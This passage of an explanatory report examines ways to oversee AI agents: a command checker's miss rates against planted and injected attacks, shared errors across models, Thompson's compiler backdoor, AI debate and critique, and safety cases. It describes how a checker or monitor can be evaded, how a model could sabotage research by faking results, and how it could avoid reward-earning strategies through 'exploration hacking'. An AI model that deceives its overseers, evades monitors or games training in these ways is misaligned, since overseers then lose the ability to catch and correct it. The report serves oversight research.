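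Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, since Apollo designed its attacks to find the checker's weaknesses. The same caution applies to the 11%, which comes from one set of planted commands. It can also be hard to tell whether a checker helps at all. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models to take over the agent with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None succeeded with auto mode on, but on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checker, so there were almost no successful attacks for the checker to prevent.

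Some of the evidence comes from another model. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

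The grading model can't let a dangerous command run, so it isn't in the product's trusted base. But the claim that auto mode does less harm in practice depends on trusting the grading model, the monitoring system that picked out the sessions, and the people who wrote the grading scales. Users also chose their own mode, so careful users or risky projects may have been more common in one group.

A grader that shares the checker's blind spots would undercount harm more in auto mode than under manual approval. Every dangerous command that gets through auto mode is one the checker misjudged, whereas most of those that get through manual approval are ones it would have caught. If the proportions in the experiment carried over and the grader overlooked half of the commands the checker missed, but no others, it would undercount harm by 50% in auto mode and by only about 6% under manual approval.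 Correcting for this would raise the auto mode figure from 2.4% to 4.8% and the manual approval figure from 6.3% to 6.7%, so auto mode would still have the lower rate. The gap would disappear if the grader overlooked about two-thirds of the checker's misses. Human graders could settle the question by rereading a random sample of sessions from each group, including those that the model graded as harmless.

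### Errors that two checks share

A common-cause error is a mistake that two checks both make because they share a weakness or a source of information. Engineers learned to worry about such errors in software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs will seldom fail on the same input, and the vote will be far more reliable than any single program.

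Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

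Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But there were 1,255 tests that at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases once a computer rounds the numbers. In a questionnaire, the programmers also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Programmers at different universities shared failures, so having different teachers and colleagues had not been enough to prevent them.

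Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions might still be worth having, but that nobody should calculate their reliability by assuming they fail independently. They also stressed that they had tested only one small program. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of inaccuracy.

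*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entrance test. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

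Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst group still failed 419 times, and the figures for the less reliable programs and groups hardly differed. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several programs shared.

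The gain is also smaller than it would be if failures were independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability expected from independent failures. When the same model had written every program in the group, the figure was below 30%.

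Models share mistakes outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of such cases, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Buying a checker from another provider therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent.

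Other studies also found that models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. None of these studies tested models that check an agent's actions, so the numbers may not apply to AI checkers, but they make independent errors a poor default assumption.

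Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what correlation costs. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual miss rates. For checkers that miss 10% and 5%, independence gives a joint miss rate of 0.5%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 2.5%, and the worst case is 5%, in which the weaker checker adds nothing. For Anthropic's testers and checker, the correlation term adds only 0.9 percentage points to the 9.5% that independence predicts, because the testers missed so much that the predicted rate was already close to its upper limit.

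The formula also explains why using a different checker doesn't always help. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and when the researchers read the models another way, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing a second checker would do better to measure how the pair performs than to go by who made the models.

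A mistake shared by two models can sometimes be detected when both contradict themselves, though not from their agreement alone. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both statements, we know both are wrong about one of them, even if we don't know which statement is false. Suppose that two checkers both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradictions then show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. The method misses the other four errors, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one is consistent.

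The payment company can't practically test whether two good checkers fail independently. If each misses one harmful change in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same change about once in a million. The company would need millions of harmful test cases to confirm this. Butler and Finelli made the corresponding argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that informal arguments aren't strong enough to justify it either.

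Some common causes lie outside the models. The gap in the payment company's policy about card details in log files would mislead any number of checkers, just as it misleads reviewers and auditors. Ron and colleagues similarly traced some of their shared failures to a passage in the specification that programmers could reasonably implement in two ways.

### Checking one tool with another

The obvious way to find out whether a checker works is to check it with another tool, which then needs checking as well. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave the classic demonstration of where this can lead. The example was a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. Most compilers are themselves programs that an earlier version of the compiler translated. Thompson's attack has three steps:

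1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password.
2. Alter it again so that whenever it translates a compiler, it inserts both alterations.
3. Translate this altered compiler once, install the result, and delete the alterations from the source code.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But the installed compiler puts the alterations into every new compiler it builds, so the secret password survives. Even a careful reading of the source code won't reveal it. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you didn't totally create yourself, and the lecture's subtitle suggests that it may matter more "to trust the people who wrote the software".

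Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a defence against Thompson's attack. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the output matches the suspect compiler exactly, the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source. This detects the attack unless the second compiler contains a matching alteration. It doesn't end the regress of trust, but an attacker now has to corrupt two unrelated tools in the same way, and the defender can choose the second one.

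AI checkers have a similar problem, with a weaker defence. A checker's instructions are as readable as source code, but its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, so reading the instructions won't show how it will behave. Wheeler's exact comparison won't work either, because separately trained models never have the same weights and will sometimes disagree even when neither has been compromised. The company has to compare their behaviour instead, which can miss errors the models share. According to Willison, auto mode's checker in March 2026 was apparently Claude Sonnet 4.6, which would mean a Claude model was checking the actions of other Claude models. If the model that graded the field sessions was also a Claude model, three layers of evidence could share one weakness without anyone intending it.

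The chain of tools can end with a test whose answer somebody knows in advance. In the experiment with planted commands, the researchers chose each command because it was dangerous, so no model had to decide whether it was. That makes the 11% miss rate easier to trust than the field comparison, but the rate still depends on the researchers' judgment of what is dangerous and their ability to think of commands like those a real agent would produce.

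### Whether a fallible component can support a guarantee

Some security researchers think no model should have this role. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) regard the trusted base as something an attacker can't influence. Their example is a hardware setting that prevents a computer from running the contents of certain areas of memory as instructions. Every defence built on that setting relies on it working every time.

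Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons why a language model can't replace a conventional program as the trusted enforcer of a policy. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden actions leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can prove this for some conventional programs. Small changes to a model's input can also change its output, so attackers can use automated search to find harmless-looking inputs that get a forbidden action through. The researchers describe building provable defences on such a component as "perhaps impossible".

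*AgentKernel* keeps the agent's own model out of the trusted base but includes two other models, one to screen what the agent reads and one to judge its actions. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how well these two withstand attack, and that a failure in one could spread to other defences. It gives priority to reducing reliance on them, either by removing models or by proving that the fixed rules around them are sufficient protection if they fail.

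*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts every model outside the trusted base, including those that classify or summarise, and keeps inside only the software that enforces decisions. But it acknowledges that some policies need a classifier, for instance to recognise sensitive data, and that the enforcing software acts on the classifier's answer without guaranteeing that it is correct. If the guarantee is that no sensitive data leaves the company, a wrong answer from the classifier can break it, so the classifier belongs in the trusted base for that guarantee, even though the paper puts it outside.

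In practice, the alternative to a checker may be worse, since a measured miss rate of 11% is better than one of 86%. People are probabilistic components too, and Christodorescu and colleagues themselves say that language models resemble people in making mistakes. Their objection to relying on a checker therefore applies at least as strongly to relying on an approval prompt, and a company that replaced its checker with tired users for this reason would be less safe.

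Which argument should prevail depends on what the company wants to guarantee. If it wants to promise that no destructive command will ever run, miss rates of 11% and 86% are both too high, and it needs fixed rules that make such commands impossible. If it promises a failure rate, a fallible checker can support that promise, as imperfect tests do in Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method, provided the company has measured the checker's miss rate on the kinds of action it will face. That measurement is much less useful against an attacker who adapts to the checker, because the attacker will look for cases missing from the test set.

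When many people use the same checker, one mistake can affect all of them at once without anyone noticing, a further weakness that average miss rates don't show. Users differ, so a command that one approves may alarm another. If 20 users independently received the same dangerous command, and each had only a 5.2% chance of blocking it, as testers did with the commands the checker missed, there would still be about a 65% chance that at least one would refuse it and perhaps report it. Twenty copies of one checker would probably all give the same wrong answer, even though the checker protects each user much better on average.

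Fixed rules and a checker can also be used together. If the payment company's agent has no access to the live database, no verdict from the checker can let it delete customer records there. The checker then needs to judge only what the rules can't express. If rules stopped nine out of ten harmful actions and the checker missed 11% of the rest, 1.1% of all harmful actions would get through. The true figure would probably be higher, because the harmful actions that rules don't stop are also likely to be harder for a checker to recognise.

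## Debate and critique as aids to a human judge

Besides telling a reviewer whether an action looks safe, an AI adviser can search a long piece of work and give the reviewer one small point to check. In critique, a model looks for flaws in an output and describes them. In debate, two models argue about the output until their disagreement narrows to something a person can settle. UK AISI describes such methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones where human judgment is reliable. A reviewer with this help no longer has to find a flaw, but still has to recognise it when a model points it out. Someone also has to establish that the search was thorough and that answering the small question settles the larger one.

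### Critique, from flaw to verdict

Suppose the payment company's agent submits 400 lines of code for issuing refunds. If the bank takes more than 30 seconds to reply, the code treats the request as failed and sends it again, so some customers are refunded twice. A reviewer with 3.6 minutes would probably miss this. A critic model reads all 400 lines and reports that line 212 resends a refund without checking whether the first one went through. The reviewer reads the lines around 212, runs the code against a test bank that replies after 40 seconds, sees two refunds and rejects the change.

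The reviewer didn't have to trust the critic here, because the test would have exposed a false criticism. But if the critic overlooks the timeout, the reviewer has no criticism to test.

The combined catch rate is calculated the same way as for any AI adviser. A reviewer working alone might catch 40% of harmful changes. If a critic points out the flaw in 60% of harmful changes, and the reviewer accepts 90% of those criticisms and still catches 40% of the flaws the critic misses, together they catch 70%. But the reviewer may do worse on the flaws the critic misses, as Anthropic's testers did on the commands the checker missed, or may stop looking once the critic has finished. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the flaws the critic misses, the total falls to 58%. If the critic also raises so many false alarms that the reviewer accepts only half of its valid criticisms, the total falls to 34%,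 which is less than the reviewer would catch alone.

OpenAI ran the best-known early experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its comments to the contractors' in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the people seem to have contributed mainly by filtering out false criticisms.

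People may contribute less as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to succeed, and found that the evaluators probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. A reviewer who remembers that a particular bank is always slow has this kind of knowledge, but the next model may have it too.

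### The debate game

A criticism can itself be wrong, and so can a criticism of the criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this regress into a game between two models, Alice and Bob:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
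5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

After training, the developer can stop at step 2, where the model gives its answer, and skip the debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle whether this is true in any particular setting.

They illustrated the game with counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six, but the judge hasn't counted.

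1. Bob objects, so Alice has to split her claim. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7.
2. Bob challenges the second half. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice says there is one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16.
4. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't.
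5. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime in a different part of the range, but it had to be in one of them because the parts must add up to the whole. The judge did a few sums and checked one number. Each further split doubles the range the debate can cover, so 30 splits and one check are enough for the numbers up to about a billion. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

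Irving and colleagues expressed the general result in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. An algorithm like this can answer the questions in the class P by itself. If a model proposes an answer and H only checks it, the pair can handle the class NP. In a debate about a question q, where x₀, x₁ and so on are the statements, Alice can win exactly when

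∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can answer with another, and so on until H accepts. With a polynomial number of turns, this covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

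The theorem assumes a judge chosen to suit each problem, who applies its rule without error and can't be charmed or confused. It also assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy. They thought that above some level of judging ability, debate would be limited mainly by the models' own abilities, but said that nobody knew whether people reach that level.

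The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the computation has s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For about a million steps, the limit is 23 bits, of which 20 identify Bob's step and three give that step's two inputs and its output. But the verdict on the whole computation then depends on a single check.

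In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues describe how a debate might work in code review. One model writes a large change, and a second model claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up the version number.

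But the judge must be able to see the real version number. Irving and colleagues point out that debate fails if debaters can reveal false evidence, since debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. The software that shows the judge the version number is therefore in the trusted computing base, for the same reason as the display behind an approval prompt.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

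Bob wins the argument about primes because he can always tell which half of a false claim is false. In experiments around 2020, researchers found arguments where the honest side couldn't do this. In these obfuscated arguments, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can locate the false one, even if both know one must be false.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, 99 of them true. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is false. If he has to challenge one and picks at random, he has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. In the other 99% of debates, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins. Training would then reward her for arguing this way.

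One remedy is to make debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could check, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). For a code change, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and the debate would be much less able to focus on one small part.

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find the error. Alice, now the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither model can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

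In a simplified version of the 100-step example, Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't show that any of these figures is wrong. But a 1% chance of error in each of 100 steps can add up to a 100% chance that at least one step is false, so the steps don't establish the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without needing much more computing power.

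The method makes it harder for honest provers to win. Bob could give 99% to each of 100 steps that are all true, and Alice would gain little by showing that one of them deserved 100%. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. In code review, this might mean providing enough overlapping tests that the change still looks sound when Bob doubts each test a little. For some true claims, the prover may be unable to find a stable argument efficiently, and the method then rejects them. Such a debate is "fail-secure" in Lampson and colleagues' sense, because the lack of a stable argument makes it less useful but not less safe.

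An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error. A developer who relies on the theorem therefore also relies on the people who checked it.

### How well people judge debates

Most experiments assign the two models opposite answers, one of them false, whereas in the 2018 game both models may tell the truth. The experiments therefore measure whether people can recognise the truth when one side has to argue against it. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the model.

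Early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount that short debates failed to help people with hard reading questions in 2022. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar arrangement with science-fiction stories. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format. The payment company's reviewers can see all the code but don't have time to read it, so they are arguably in a similar position to the judges in these experiments.

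Two recent experiments recorded people's answers before and after they received help.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease in 896 sessions, split equally between debate and consultancy. The models had reference sources, and participants could question the models. Debate had its clearest advantage among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, debate scored 4.7 points higher than consultancy, a gap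 that could be due to chance.

An opposing debater seems to protect judges from being talked out of a right answer. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues unopposed, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

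Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, as debate topics and had each person judge only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, but with two answers to choose from, ignoring the debate and tossing a coin would have raised it to 50%. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people judged these debates, so the true final accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Debate's nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. A larger pool, which added people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, gives firmer evidence that debate helps, with 61.3% choosing the right answer. Even in this pool, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did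 not have domain experts verify them, so some could be mislabeled.

Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues regrouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

Presentation can shift verdicts without any change in the facts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about which suspect was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a common bias. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict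 of at least one AI judge. Speaking order also affected accuracy.

People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This may be because better judges look for evidence, but Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether instructions or checklists could direct everyone's attention to it.

None of these figures would support a strict guarantee. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and a dispute about a version number should be far easier to judge than one about mirror life. But the debates ended after a fixed number of turns instead of continuing until a simple check could settle them, so they provide little evidence of how accurate people would be in the kind of debate the theory describes.

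### Replacing the judge with a model

Training may require far more debates than people have time to judge, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. The model's accuracy then matters as much as the accuracy of the people it imitates.

Evidence about AI judges is mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave debates to models without assigning them prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. These models already knew many of the answers, so debate had little to add, and nobody had trained them to imitate human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped only when the debaters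 were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Longer debates may compensate for a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model answers, another criticises the answer, and the first may then reply. A weakened AI judge that saw the reply was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that didn't. This is encouraging for developers who can't obtain better judges, but the weaker judge's accuracy still started lower and fell at a similar rate during training.

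### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. The argument has four main premises, all of which depend on people.

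| Premise | Human judgments involved |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. | Researchers decide that training has levelled off, that outputs look reasonable and that the models aren't holding back. |
| A model that plays this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases. | Judges settle the final subclaims, and researchers decide that this form of debate leads to the truth. |
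| The error rate stays low while the system is in use. | Staff set up continued training correctly and keep it running. |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm. | Experts decide what is unacceptable and how many bad actions it would take. |

The first premise is hard to establish because a model might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, it might never point out a certain kind of flaw. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking" and require evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial rewards. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence. They also say their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to good play is "mostly a hunch".

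For the second premise, the developer can't compare the system's answers with the truth, because people would need help to know the truth. The sketch instead uses a hypothetical process, M, which explores every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge settle each line of debate. M would take far too much computation to run. The developer argues first that M's answers would be mostly true, and second that debate gives nearly the same answers while following only one line. A theorem might establish the second claim, but the first depends on people being good judges and on the simulations of them being accurate.

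The third and fourth premises work only where a small number of mistakes can't do serious damage. A payment system often wouldn't qualify, since one bad change can leak every customer's card details. During deployment, every answer or action goes through debate, and the developer regularly retrains the system on the results. A separate version of the model also checks the finished research paper in repeated debates, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, and that getting good human input will be among the hardest parts.

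### Random and systematic errors

According to the safety case sketch, a judge's random errors "should wash out over the course of training". Systematic errors don't wash out, because training treats them as correct verdicts.

Two judges who are each right 77.5% of the time can have different effects on training. The first is equally reliable on every question, so a true answer wins 77.5% of debates on any topic. Training with this judge always favours telling the truth, although progress is slower than with a perfect judge. The second judge is right 80% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on a particular 5% of them. On those questions a false answer wins 70% of debates, so a model that learns to win will learn to give false answers there, and will do so more consistently with further training.

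Adding judges also helps when each judge is usually right, but not when a shared bias makes them usually wrong. If five independent judges decide by majority vote, an individual accuracy of 80% becomes 94% for the panel, but 30% becomes 16%. Repeating the checks of the research paper has the same limitation, because debates that depend on the same human bias are likely to pass the same false claim each time.

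Random errors by the judge are tolerable only in training, where they average out over many verdicts. If the payment company holds a debate about a change and merges it if the judge approves, a single random error can let a bad change through.

Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to AI research questions that don't involve value judgments, partly because they expect less systematic bias there. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that many tasks in AI safety research lack clear criteria and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. AI researchers could then produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive.

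*Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose the refund code passes five tests, but all five use the same faulty imitation of the bank. A debate that examines one test at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, and a judge who treats the five passes as independent evidence will be far too confident.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

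UK AISI has proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. At the start of a debate, Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set of questions.

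The remedy needs a definition of "all questions". Tests on ordinary questions might show that people are wrong only 1% of the time, but if trained debaters steered half of their debates towards the questions people get wrong, the judge would be wrong in about half the debates. A developer can see which questions the trained debaters put to people, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

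Bob's power to reject answers may also be too strong. One objection in the discussion of the proposal is that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could use his allowance to reject every answer that matters. If the dispute concerned refunds, he might reject every answer people give about refunds, blocking true claims along with false ones.

It is also unclear how to choose ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. A reply in the same discussion suggests two methods. One is to have larger or more expert teams answer some questions again. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second method finds a value that allows useful progress, but it doesn't show that people's real error rate is below that value.

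Other proposals try to reduce the errors themselves. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Somebody has to decide which claims to block, so blocking won't correct for a bias that nobody has noticed.

### Judgments removed and added

Debate and critique can remove two demanding judgments from the trusted base: finding the flaw in a long piece of work, and understanding all of it well enough to declare it sound. The reviewer also doesn't have to trust either debater's word, because each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

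The guarantee still requires at least one of the two models to be able and willing to point out any serious flaw. In both of the before-and-after experiments, the debaters were copies of the same model. Such copies could miss the same flaw, and then neither would point it out to the judge.

The rest of the trusted computing base depends on when the debate takes place. If the payment company uses debate to review each change, it has to trust the source of the evidence, the judge's instructions for choosing a winner, and the judge's verdict on the final point. It can test the whole arrangement by planting known bugs and counting how many get through. Poor play by the models will show up in that count, at least for bugs like the ones it planted, so the company doesn't need to prove that they reached ideal play.

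If the developer uses debate only to train a model and then lets the model work unsupervised, no reviewer sees the individual changes. The guarantee then depends on whether training produced the intended behaviour and whether that behaviour persists on new tasks. It also depends on the simulated judge, the theorem about the debate game and its assumptions, and the estimate of how often people are systematically wrong. A few judgments by researchers replace the reviewers' daily decisions, and a mistake in any of those judgments could affect every change the model makes.

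## Machine-checked proofs and the judgments they leave

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A program called the kernel checks the steps against fixed rules of logic, so no person has to judge the argument, whereas in a debate a person still has to judge the last point in dispute. An untrusted AI model can write the proof, because the kernel should reject it if it contains a mistake.

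### How a small program checks a large proof

This design meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath proof-checking project in the 1960s. A proof assistant (a program for writing formal proofs) meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. The rest of the assistant then doesn't need to be small or reliable. Lampson and colleagues' design for granting access divides the work in the same way.

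Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, has what Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". Suppose the payment company's refund code pays out whichever is smaller, the amount a customer asks for or the amount they paid. In Lean, the company can prove that a refund never exceeds the payment:

```
theorem refund_ok (asked paid : Nat) :
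    min asked paid ≤ paid :=
  Nat.min_le_right asked paid
```

The statement comes before the `:=` sign, and the proof, a single fact from Lean's library, comes after it. `Nat` means a whole number, here a number of pence. Lean treats each statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement. If an AI had cited the wrong fact, the two wouldn't match.

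Anyone who relies on this theorem still has to trust four things:

- The kernel must reject every invalid proof.
- The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, must not contradict one another. Most Lean proofs use only three. An author could also add the desired theorem as an axiom, so people who check a proof list the axioms it uses.
- The machine must run the kernel correctly, which involves a compiler, an operating system and a processor.
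- The formal statement must mean what people think it means.

A person has to judge the last of these, and no kernel can help.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

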